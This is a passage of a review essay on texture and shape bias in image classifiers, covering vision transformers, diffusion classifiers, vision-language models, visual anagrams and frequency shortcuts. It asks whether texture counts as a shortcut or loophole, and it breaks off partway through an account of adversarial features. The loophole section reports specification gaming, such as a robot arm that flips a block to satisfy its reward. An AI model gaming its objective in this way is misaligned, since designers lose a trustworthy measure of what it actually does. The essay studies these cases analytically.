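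### Very large transformers and image generators

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, which has a shape bias of 87%. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, who turned image generators into classifiers, call it the previous state of the art in shape bias, although a DeiT-S trained only on stylised images had scored higher.

Two of their three generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the generator reconstruct it once for each class, following a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". They chose the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original. The table gives results for these and other systems, with average accuracy on the 17 sets of unfamiliar pictures in the last column.

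| System | Shape bias | Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% |
| ViT-L, 14 million pictures | 42% | 73% |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion pictures | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
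| Imagen | 99% | 71% |

ViT-22B has far more weights than ViT-L and was trained on nearly 300 times as many images, so the 45-point difference between them can't be attributed to model size or training data alone.

The generators' scores depend partly on noise. Jaini and colleagues found that the reconstructions had usually lost their texture, and suggested that removing noise favours a picture's coarse structure over its detail. To test this, they added the same kind of noise to a ResNet-50's training pictures, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test pictures as well raised it to 78% but lowered accuracy by 14 points. Low resolution may also contribute, since Imagen's input pictures were only 64 pixels wide. It can't fully explain the scores, though, because Stable Diffusion started from pictures 512 pixels wide and still scored 93%.

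CLIP's two rows describe the same network with different prompts. Its shape bias was 80% with a single prompt for each class and 57% with a combination of 80 prompts, which also made it far more accurate. Changing the prompts therefore shifted its shape bias by 23 percentage points, more than the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-L.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, such as GPT-4V, join an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. Many use CLIP's transformer as the encoder. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the cue-conflict pictures in two ways. In one test, the model chose from the 16 categories, listed as lettered options. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a separate program matched to the category closest in meaning.

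Gavrikov and colleagues measured shape bias in vision-language models using a multiple-choice task and a description task. Among models that could do both, shape bias averaged 61.6% on multiple choice and 63.9% on descriptions. On multiple choice it ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most models scored higher than CLIP, which scored roughly 60% on the same pictures, but all scored far below people. The paper concludes that language makes these models more shape-biased than image encoders alone.

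Their own comparison of 11 models with the encoders inside them gives this only weak support. Shape bias rose significantly in two models and fell significantly in two, with changes between −9.5 and +7.4 points, and the other seven showed no significant change. The language model does alter the answers, since models and their encoders often disagreed on individual pictures, but it doesn't consistently shift them towards shape. The 60% reference point is also less certain than it looks, because CLIP's score varied so much with its prompts in the other study, though Gavrikov and colleagues report that other wordings gave consistent results in theirs.

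The three models whose confidence could be examined assigned nearly all the probability to a single option. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of cases. So the model seems to use one cue and discard the other, even though the encoder passes on information about both.

The researchers tried to steer these models with prompts. Asking for the "primary shape" changed little, while asking for the texture moved answers towards texture. They then had another language model write prompts and revise them repeatedly based on the resulting scores. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often the model named one of the two cues. They searched for these prompts on the same pictures they used for scoring, so the range may not carry over to other tests. A larger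 language model was no easier to steer.

People are also hard to steer. In the 2018 experiment, participants told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%. Gavrikov and colleagues note the similarity, but those participants may not have recognised many of the textures.

Language can also guide a network's training without becoming part of a chat model. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of doing this with ordinary labelled photographs. In the explicit method, a language model turns a description of each class into a list of numbers. For every batch of *N* pictures, the program makes a table *S*ₗ of how similar the descriptions of their classes are, and a table *S*ᵥ of how similar the image network's features are. It adds the difference between the tables to the usual loss:

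*L* = *L*(labels) + *λ* · (1/*N*²) · ‖*S*ᵥ − *S*ₗ‖²

A description of a tabby cat resembles that of a tiger more than that of a bus, so the loss pushes the network to represent cats and tigers similarly. The implicit method inserts a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and the final classifier, with no extra loss.

Both methods moved answers from texture towards shape on conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet. Accuracy gains depended on the architecture. With 100 ImageNet classes, the explicit method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but a vision transformer's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. Gowda and colleagues suggest that attention may already capture part of what the language model offers. But the transformer started 17 points behind, and transformers need a lot of data, so it may have had too few images to learn from.

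### Visual anagrams

None of these scores shows whether a network recognises whole objects. Kim and colleagues found that the textures in cue-conflict pictures can carry pieces of shape. A network can also score higher just by getting worse at texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez tried to measure the use of global shape directly.

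Each visual anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A diffusion model makes both images at once, starting from noise. At each step, the model estimates what noise to remove to get closer to a wolf. A program then rearranges the pieces, and the model estimates what noise to remove to get closer to an elephant. The program puts the second estimate back in the original order, adds it to the first, and removes the combined noise. Every picture imitates black paint on a grey background.

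Since the pieces are identical, a network that only adds up evidence from separate pieces must give the same answer to both pictures. A pair counts only if the network names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed on average once in 81 pairs. The researchers tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs, and the table shows some of the results.

| Network | Training | Pairs with both right |
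|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary position codes | labels | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | no labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | captions | 77.8% |

The ordinary transformer solved 17 of the 72 pairs, slightly more than ResNet-50, which solved 12. The transformer trained with captions solved 56, though it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the one trained with labels (75.0% against 76.4%). The best networks came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

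Position codes also affected the transformer's score, which more than doubled when rotary codes replaced the standard ones. Standard codes give each patch a fixed place in the grid, while rotary codes let the network compare patches by their relative positions. The improvement fits the task, which depends on how the pieces are arranged relative to each other.

Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest responses all raised the shape bias but improved anagram scores little or not at all. Across all 86 networks, shape bias and anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

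Doshi and colleagues credit the training objective. DINOv2 is trained to match its output for a small crop of a picture to a second network's output for a larger crop, which should encourage it to relate parts to the whole. Matching pictures with captions may have a similar effect. But the top networks were also trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, so the effects of the objective and the data are hard to separate.

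To see how the networks solved the anagrams, the researchers restricted DINOv2's attention in one layer at a time. When patches could attend only to others at most two steps away, the score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When they could attend only to more distant patches, the score hardly changed. This shows that DINOv2 relates separate parts of the picture. But two steps are only 28 pixels and an anagram piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network might solve some anagrams from the way neighbouring pieces fit together, without processing the whole animal. The failure of the BagNets rules out only solutions that fit within 33 pixels.

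The anagram score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with attending to the object instead of the background was 0.76, against 0.32. The robustness studies of stylised and edge-trained networks lack this kind of evidence, since they never tested a network that was good at global shape. These are still correlations, and the large training sets of the top networks could explain both their anagram scores and their other abilities. The anagram pictures also cover only nine animals in one painted style. A second set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking, but a diffusion model made both sets.

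### Newer tests of shape

One explanation for texture bias was that networks have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether recent transformers can tell the two apart by shape. Most could, whether they had learned from labels, unlabelled pictures or captions, and random textures made no difference in several of them. The test used a probe on the networks' internal features, so it shows that the features contain this information, but not that the networks base their answers on it.

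Models do much worse when the shape exists only in the layout of a scene. On the hidden-shape scenes that Lu and colleagues used, the best ordinary vision transformer named the shape 17.1% of the time, and a CLIP transformer 15.5%. Of three multimodal models told to look for the shape, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with 21.2%. GPT-4o got 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. These multimodal models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

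All of them fell well short of the 36.2% that a ResNet-50 reached after the strongest developmental training. After the milder version of that training, shape bias on cue-conflict pictures was high, but only 16.4% of the hidden shapes were found. Developmental training also raised the shape bias of other architectures, including vision transformers, so better training images can help both convolutional networks and transformers.

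## Does texture meet the definition of a shortcut?

Under the definition Geirhos and colleagues gave in 2020, a classifier that relies mainly on texture is taking a shortcut if it is tested on sketches, but not if it is tested on new photographs. Texture is a hard case because the definition doesn't specify which test to use or which solution people intended, and reasonable people disagree about both.

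### Four kinds of decision rule

A decision rule is any procedure that gives every possible picture a label. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules for a task into four sets, each inside the one before, and illustrate them with the stars and moons that a small network told apart by position:

- The largest set holds every possible rule, however bad. One is to answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which fails because moons have white pixels too.
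- Inside it are the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these overfit, meaning that they go wrong on new pictures from the same source.
- Inside that set are the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test.
- The innermost set is the intended solution, which gives the right answers on o.o.d. tests as well.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails o.o.d. tests that the intended solution passes. At least three rules for telling stars from moons pass the i.i.d. test. A classifier could use position, shape or the number of white pixels. The last works because the moons were smaller than the stars.

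| Rule | New pictures, same layout | Objects in other places | Objects in other sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (what the network learned) | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |

Each altered test reveals a flaw only in a rule that relies on the feature the test changes. A researcher who had changed only the objects' sizes would have found no fault with the position rule.

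Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. The network could not have learned from the training images that people expected it to use shape. In *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient, three of the same researchers call position and shape both "valid solutions" under the training setup and write that there is no reason to expect a network to use one rather than the other. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore means that it differs from what somebody wanted, and doesn't imply that the training went wrong.

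The definition also applies to rules, whereas texture is a cue, and a rule can use several cues at once. Geirhos and colleagues call texture "an important attribute" of an object and say that relying on it becomes a problem "if other intended attributes (like shape) are ignored entirely". The word "other" implies that texture is also an intended attribute. The possible shortcut is therefore a rule that uses texture and little else. ImageNet networks only partly follow such a rule, since suppression tests show that they also depend heavily on local shape.

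### Which test does texture have to pass?

Texture passes the i.i.d. test easily. Even a BagNet with 9-pixel patches ranks the right class among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs. For o.o.d. tests, Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions: the pictures must differ clearly from the training pictures, the test must have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models must perform poorly on it.

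Sketches meet all of these conditions. A standard ResNet-50 is only about a third as accurate on them as on photographs, yet people can recognise them. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, cite experiments in which adults recognised line drawings as quickly as colour photographs, and infants recognised them the first time they saw any. However, texture bias doesn't fully explain the network's failure, since the strongly shape-biased ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures did only a little better.

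Stylised photographs are a harder test, and an ordinary ResNet-50 does even worse on them. A rule that used only texture would fail because the texture of these images comes from a randomly chosen painting. Few people would dispute that the intended answer is the label of the original photograph.

Cue-conflict pictures are harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues list them among their examples of interesting out-of-distribution tests and describe them as setting cues against each other, "such as an intended against an unintended cue". But the picture of a cat with elephant skin has a well-defined intended answer only if we have already decided that shape is what counts. Participants in the 2018 experiment were told that there was no right or wrong answer, and someone who weighs the two cues by how often they occur in photographs can arrive at "elephant". These pictures can show that a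 network and a person disagree, but concluding that the network, rather than the person, is taking a shortcut requires a further assumption.

Renditions are depictions such as cartoons, paintings and toys, and the widely used ImageNet-R collection has renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. People call a plush elephant an elephant, so the intended answer is clear even though the toy's texture is plush.

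How badly a network fails also depends on how much shape information the test images contain. The conference abstract *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a test in which people and networks named objects with their usual texture replaced. People named the shapes much better than any of the networks did, but the gap was smaller when the images contained depth cues than when they showed only an outer contour.

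ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, leaves textures intact. A ResNet-50 with modern training scores 80.1% on ImageNet and 74.2% on ImageNet-v2. This drop is much smaller than the one on sketches, and texture is still a good cue for classifying these photographs.

A rule that used only outlines would fail on close-ups of elephant hide, although people can usually name the animal from such pictures. On a test made of close-ups, then, relying on shape alone would be the shortcut. Such tests are rare, partly because of the condition that current models must struggle on a test. Geirhos and colleagues include this condition because researchers have limited time and should spend it on hard cases. But if researchers build only tests on which texture fails, the published results will overstate how often it fails.

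### Frequency shortcuts

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) compared the same networks on tests that keep texture and tests that don't. They looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of wave patterns that alone are enough for a network to recognise a class. Removing one frequency at a time and measuring the loss would have taken an estimated 8,500 hours for ImageNet, so they devised a faster search that took 220 hours.

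The search treats an image's frequencies as a square map, divides the map into squares 56 units wide, and draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the squares. It filters images to keep only the selected frequencies, then keeps the selections on which the network performs best for a given class. It divides those selections into smaller squares and draws 60% again, continuing for six rounds in total, down to squares 2 units wide. About 5% of the frequencies remain at the end (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

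Wang and colleagues count a class as subject to a shortcut if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of the class's pictures from that 5% of the frequencies. At the strictest threshold they discuss, 90%, only one class qualified: "window screen", a fine regular mesh that is nearly pure texture. ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the filtered window screens but only 66% of the unfiltered ones, so removing the other 95% of the frequencies improved its accuracy on this class.

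They ran the search on two ResNets and two transformers, and then compared the shortcut classes with the remaining classes on other test sets.

| Test set | Texture | Accuracy on shortcut classes, compared with other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 | kept | higher |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather) | largely kept | higher |
| Tiny changes designed to fool the network | largely kept | higher |
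| Sketches | mostly gone | about the same |
| Renditions | gone or replaced | lower |

One of their examples is a photograph of a dugong, a large sea mammal. The network classified the original as "dugong" with 99.9% confidence, and with 99.8% confidence after a change in contrast. For a sketch of a dugong, its top prediction was "buckler", a small shield, with 9.9% confidence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that frequency shortcuts, most of which they match with textures, help or hurt depending on the kind of test. They use "shortcut" in both cases, for any small set of frequencies that is enough for recognition. Under the 2020 definition, the same rule would be a shortcut when tested on renditions and an ordinary good rule when tested on fog. Wang and colleagues warn that success on texture-preserving tests can give a false impression of generalisation, because those tests share the cue.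 That warning is fair if the network will be used on cartoons, but the impression isn't false if it will only be shown photographs.

A weakness of this comparison is that it is between different classes. A class that a network can recognise from 5% of the frequencies may just be an easy class, and that alone would explain the higher scores on photographs. It would explain less well why the advantage disappears on sketches and reverses on renditions. The frequencies also don't always correspond to texture. In a smaller dataset, the frequencies that identified airplanes corresponded to straight lines in the picture.

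One of the transformers, a compact design called CCT, showed the strongest signs of frequency shortcuts. It was about as accurate on ImageNet as the ResNet-50 (80.6% against 80.1%) but much more accurate on damaged photographs (57.7% against 48.9%). Wang and colleagues found that CCT also used other information, even for classes with a strong shortcut, and they suggest that relying on a few frequencies does little harm if the network also learns the rest. That fits the 2020 complaint, which was about ignoring shape. But this is at most weak evidence, because it comes from only two networks that differ in many ways.

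### Errors on unaltered photographs

If texture misled networks on ordinary photographs, it would matter less how people or networks classify sketches and stylised cats. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for such errors in ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers collected because ImageNet networks misclassified them with high confidence. They noticed that the photographs ResNet-50 had mistaken for honeycombs showed similar surfaces, whatever the objects were.

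To measure this they first gave the network 362,880 synthetic texture images of 56 kinds, such as striped, waffled and cobwebbed, and counted which class it named for each. From the counts they calculated how strongly texture *t* goes with class *c*:

association = *p*(*c* | *t*) · *p*(*t* | *c*) · (1 − *H*ₜ) · (1 − *H*_c)

Here *p*(*c* | *t*) is the share of images of texture *t* that the network called *c*, and *p*(*t* | *c*) is the share of its *c* answers that came from texture *t*. The two *H* terms are entropies, which are larger when the answers are spread more evenly over many classes or textures. The score is high when, for example, the network calls nearly all striped images "zebra" and rarely gives that answer for other textures.

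The classifier labeled more than 25,000 of the texture images, about 7%, with over 96% confidence. It has to assign one of its 1,000 classes even to an image that shows none of them, but it could have spread the probability across many classes. So some textures are enough on their own to produce a confident answer.

Hoak and colleagues then assigned each real photograph the texture whose row of association scores best matched the network's 1,000 output probabilities for that photograph. On ordinary ImageNet test photographs, networks were up to 67 points more accurate when a photograph had the most common texture for its class than when it had another. In ImageNet-A, over 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the most common one for their true class. They conclude that texture bias explains the networks' errors on these photographs.

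This doesn't follow, because the method derives a photograph's texture from the network's own output. If a network misclassifies a photo of a lizard as a honeycomb, its output resembles its outputs for honeycombed textures, so the method assigns the photo a honeycombed texture whether or not the lizard has one. Confident mistakes will therefore nearly always be paired with the texture of the wrong class. Even a texture drawn at random from the 56 would differ from the true class's texture about 98% of the time (55 out of 56), so the 90% figure is weak evidence by itself.

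In the one check that did not rely on the network, ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best of four textures, one of which was the method's choice. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but 13% for "cobwebbed". The method evidently picks up something visible. But the students judged ImageNet's own test photographs, most of which a network classifies correctly, while the conclusion is about ImageNet-A photographs.

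ImageNet-A is also an extreme case of the condition that models must struggle, because its creators chose photographs that networks misclassified. The dataset can therefore show how networks fail, but not how often they will.

### Grass, metal tokens and elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues discuss two other cues that almost everyone would call shortcuts: grass in photographs of animals and metal tokens in chest X-rays. Networks that recognise cows on pasture fail on cows at the beach, and a network may label green hills with no animals on them "a herd of grazing sheep". Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested convolutional networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Technicians lay a small metal token on the patient, which shows up in the corner of the image. Each hospital places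 the token a little differently, and a network had learned to recognise the hospital from it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of the patients X-rayed at one hospital have pneumonia and 1% at another. A classifier that reads only the token can rate every patient from the first hospital as 30 times as likely to be ill, and it will score well on a test that mixes patients from both. But it can't tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital, and its ratings are useless at a third.

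Elephant skin seems different from the hospital token and the grass because it is part of the elephant. The token depends on where the scan was taken and the grass on where the photo was taken, but an elephant still has its skin when it is photographed on a beach.

Whether a texture is part of the object doesn't settle whether it is a shortcut. Hoak and colleagues found that ResNet-50 strongly associates waffled textures with waffles and paisley patterns with aprons. Both patterns belong to the object, but the grid distinguishes a waffle from a pancake, while an apron with another print is still an apron. Hoak and colleagues call for research into when a network should learn a texture.

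It may be more useful to ask whether a cue can change while the label stays the same, and how often that happens in the images the classifier will meet, than to ask whether the cue is part of the object. A waffle without its grid is no longer a waffle, but the print on an apron changes all the time, and cows quite often appear away from grass. An elephant painted pink is still an elephant, so its skin, like the grass around a cow, can change without changing the label. The skin differs from the grass in how often it changes. Pink or plush elephants are rare in photographs but common among drawings and toys.

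Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used "spurious" in its statistical sense, to mean that one thing doesn't cause the other. Most objected to a cue because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, wasn't one people would use, or could do harm. Bell and Wang ask which of these objections applies to the metal token. The table applies all four to each of the three cues.

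| Objection | Metal token | Grass | Elephant skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the task | yes | mostly, since it isn't the cow | no |
| Fails on new data | yes, at other hospitals | yes, on beaches | on drawings and toys, hardly on photographs |
| People wouldn't use it | yes | only a little | less than shape |
| Could do harm | yes, a missed diagnosis | depends on the use | depends on the use |

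The entry for grass in the third row reflects Geirhos and colleagues' point that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but do much better than networks when those surroundings are missing.

Bell and Wang also give an example of a cue that is statistically spurious but still useful. The brightness of the night sky doesn't cause the tides, but the moon's phase affects both, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well. No change of scene will break that link, whereas photographing cows on a beach breaks the link between cows and grass. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that doesn't predict the label. By that definition, elephant skin would not be spurious. Grass would be spurious only if the definition refers to pictures beyond the training set, because grass predicts cows very well among the training photographs.

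### People as the standard

The objection that people would mostly use shape counts more clearly against texture than the other three do. Human judgement is often used as a proxy for the intended solution, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that it shouldn't always be. In medicine, for instance, the aim may be to do better than people. Networks also use information in texture that people miss, as the test with grey patches showed.

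The 2020 paper includes a story about how easily experimenters' senses shape the answer they expect. Rats learned a maze whose walls differed slightly in colour, which was surprising because rats barely see colour. They were using the smell of the paint, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the walls apart.

In 2022, Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović and Jeffrey Bowers tested how people choose between cues when both are new to them. As Bowers and colleagues describe the design, the experimenters invented categories of objects in which both an object's global shape and one other feature indicated its category. In one version, the other feature was a small patch of a particular colour at a place where no object from another category had a patch. In another version, it was the colour of one segment of the object. People could have learned the categories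 from either cue. Some pictures had the extra feature without the shape that normally went with it.

People relied on shape. They could not learn to use some of the other features at all, even though those features indicated the category just as shape did. Networks relied heavily on these same features.

The researchers then gave the networks a shape bias beforehand by training them on images in which shape indicated the category and texture didn't. When these networks learned the new objects, they again relied on the non-shape features. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of the 50 layers of a shape-biased ResNet-50, so that only the last layer could learn.

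Bowers and colleagues take this as evidence that different training histories don't explain the difference between people and networks, contrary to what Hermann and colleagues had concluded. I would not go that far, because the pretraining made only texture useless as a cue and gave the networks no reason to ignore where a patch lies. A child's visual experience differs from a few million still images in many other ways.

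Their broader explanation is that human vision developed to work out which solid object produced the image on the retina, rather than to label pictures, and that it uses built-in rules of thumb that favour shape. A network that learns only to match pictures with labels may never acquire those rules.

The preference is also for a particular kind of shape. In experiments from 1996, people learned figures made of connected lines and then saw altered versions. They often mistook a version for the original when two lines had moved but each was still above or below its neighbour as before. They rarely did so when a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. Networks mistook both versions for the original, even after training on such relations. So a network that stops using texture doesn't necessarily adopt the human solution.

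Some of the difference between networks and people comes from what people can perceive. In a 2020 study, Malhotra's group added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on the photograph's category. Networks classified the photographs by the pixel, even when a person could barely see it. People who don't notice the pixel aren't resisting a shortcut. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) had already shown that networks pick up such fine low-level features when they predict the class, and that constraints based on biology make networks classify more like people.

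Children and networks also differ in which categories they learn easily. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) compared children and networks taught the same categories. Children had the most trouble when size defined the category and did better with shape and pattern, while the networks showed the reverse order and no shape bias.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree with Bowers and colleagues that networks often match human accuracy with strategies unlike people's, and found that the mismatch is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. Their proposed remedy is better data and learning algorithms. On either view, the intended solution comes from how people see and what they want the classifier to do, not from the labels on ordinary photographs. If Malhotra's group had intended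 the coloured segment as the answer, the networks, not the people, would have found the intended solution.

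## Is a predictive cue that nobody intended a loophole?

A loophole in a training objective is a way to score well on it while defeating its designers' purpose. A classifier can easily score well by using skin texture to recognize elephants. Whether this defeats the purpose depends on which pictures the classifier sees and what people want from it.

### The two conditions

The conditions come from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but whose reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face and satisfied the objective without the intended stacking.

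An unexpected solution isn't always a loophole. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised expert players with Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Nobody had intended that move, but the purpose was to win, and the move helped. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The second condition therefore requires a judgement about purposes, which we can't make just by measuring the network.

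On ordinary photographs, a network that recognizes elephants by their skin texture gives a high probability to the correct label, which is all the training loss rewards. It also identifies the animal correctly, which is all that someone sorting photographs by what they show needs, so texture here is more like Move 37 than like the flipped block.

The network often misclassifies pictures of sketches and plush toys, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to classify those pictures too. But the training objective did not cover them, and if it had, the network's wrong answers would have produced a high loss.

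| Case | Satisfies the objective? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm flips the block | yes | yes, in the same movement |
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | yes | no |
| Pneumonia detector reads the hospital's metal token | yes, on scans pooled from several hospitals | yes, on the same scans, since it can't tell who is ill within a hospital |
| Classifier uses texture on ordinary photographs | yes | no, if the purpose is the right name |
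| Classifier uses texture on sketches and toys | no, and training never scored them | yes, if people want them named |

By this strict test, texture isn't a loophole on photographs or sketches. The network satisfies the objective on photographs and defeats the purpose on sketches, whereas the arm did both at once. The rule the network learned extends to sketches differently from the way people expected.

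A looser definition of "loophole" also considers how the network performs after training. The designers chose the objective to get a classifier that recognizes elephants in general, but the network satisfied the objective without becoming one. Under this definition, relying on texture is a loophole, but so is nearly every failure on unfamiliar data, which means the term doesn't distinguish texture bias from other failures.

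The purpose can also change while the pictures stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flipped block is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the stated objective, but a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked. Likewise, an engineer sorting holiday photographs may not care how a network recognises elephants, but a neuroscientist who wants a model of human vision does. If the neuroscientist takes high accuracy on ordinary photographs as evidence that the network sees as people do, a network that gets its accuracy from texture meets the objective on those photographs but defeats the purpose. This is probably the best case for calling texture a loophole, but it assumes that the networks depend heavily on texture, which Burgert and colleagues dispute.

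Designers often leave such gaps without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk. It hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the designers' assumptions about the simulator had not ruled out. They write that such assumptions are usually details nobody thought of. ImageNet's organisers checked that each photograph showed the named object, but they had no particular reason to ask whether the object's surface alone was enough to identify it.

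### Is it cheating?

In The Register's 2019 article on the texture experiments, *Object-recognition AI*, Robert Geirhos said that "we may need better datasets that don't allow for this kind of 'cheating'". Geirhos was first author of the 2018 paper and a PhD student in Tübingen at the time. His complaint was about datasets that can be solved using texture alone. He gave the example of a tyre pattern that appears only in photographs of cars. People would hardly think of recognising a car by that pattern, but it might be the easiest solution for a network, because a car's shape is much bigger and changes with the viewpoint.

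Geirhos and two colleagues used the word "cheat" without quotation marks in the title of their essay in The Gradient, "Shortcuts: How Neural Networks Love to Cheat". The essay opens with a "network" that classified breast cancer with 85% accuracy, or 99% when combined with three others. The writers then reveal that all four were pigeons.

The pigeons suggest the best argument for calling it cheating: a high score leads people to believe something false about how the system earned it. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies someone else's homework. The answers are right, but the teacher can no longer use the mark to judge what the student has learned. High accuracy on ImageNet can likewise mislead people about how a network classifies images.

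But the student knows what the homework is for, whereas a classifier has no information about ImageNet's purpose. In that respect it is more like the rats that solved a colour maze by the smell of the paint. Nobody blames the rats, and the usual conclusion is that the experimenters should have controlled for smell. *Unintended cue learning*, a conference abstract about the same rats, uses a term from experimental psychology as its title but says in its text that "neural networks love to cheat". The term in the title is more accurate because it doesn't attribute a motive to the network.

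In the slides for his 2026 position paper, Kayyam agrees that networks prefer features that are easy to extract, but writes that they are "not 'cheating'", because they behave exactly as their architecture, objective and optimisation dictate. He also accepts that texture can help on ordinary images, for instance in telling similar classes apart, and asks for balanced use of texture and shape instead of strict dominance by shape.

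Kayyam's argument shows that nobody should accuse a network of bad faith, but it leaves open whether the objective had a gap in it. The robot arm that flipped the block also did exactly what its reward and training led it to do, and its behavior is a standard example of a loophole.

A third position is that the training data fit several rules equally well, so a network that learned any of them made no mistake. Ajeya Cotra illustrates this in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes. She shows readers several red objects of the same shape and calls them "thneebs". Then she shows two more objects, one with the same shape in a different colour and one that is red but a different shape, and asks which is a thneeb. Most people choose by shape, but a network trained on the red thneebs would probably choose by colour.

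Cotra writes that programmers who expected the shape rule might consider the network's use of a different rule a failure, but that there would be "no logically-deducible error". The network started from different assumptions, and nobody can prove that the human ones are correct.

The logic of this is hard to refute. But a loophole exists only where nobody breaks a rule. A company that uses a tax loophole obeys the law, and in the same way the network could have found a loophole without breaking any rule. The third position is a stronger objection to the second condition, because it raises the question of where the purpose is recorded if the training data don't contain it.

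What "thneeb" is meant to cover may not be recorded anywhere, since the word is new. But the people who voted on ImageNet's photographs already used the word "elephant", and they use it for drawings and toys as well. A standard classifier receives only a class number and about 1,300 photographs, without the word. The designers' purpose was definite enough, but they didn't convey it to the classifier. They could have conveyed more of it by including drawings among the training pictures.

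### Cues that people can't see

Most of the support for the third position comes from cues that people cannot see and so could not have intended. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, although they look unchanged to people. They argued that the alterations change patterns that really do predict the label, whereas earlier explanations had mostly treated adversarial examples as accidents of training.

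They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, whose labels *y* are +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* above zero

and it is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst change *δ* that an attacker may make:

average of the minimum over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* above zero

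Suppose, as an invented example, that *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.8 for a faint pattern, and an attacker can lower it by up to 1 in any picture. The pattern is useful but not robust, because its worst-case average is −0.2, which points to the wrong class. A floppy ear might also average 0.8, but if small changes can lower that average by only 0.1, the ear remains a good cue.

The researchers then asked whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone. They built a training set in four steps:

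1. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
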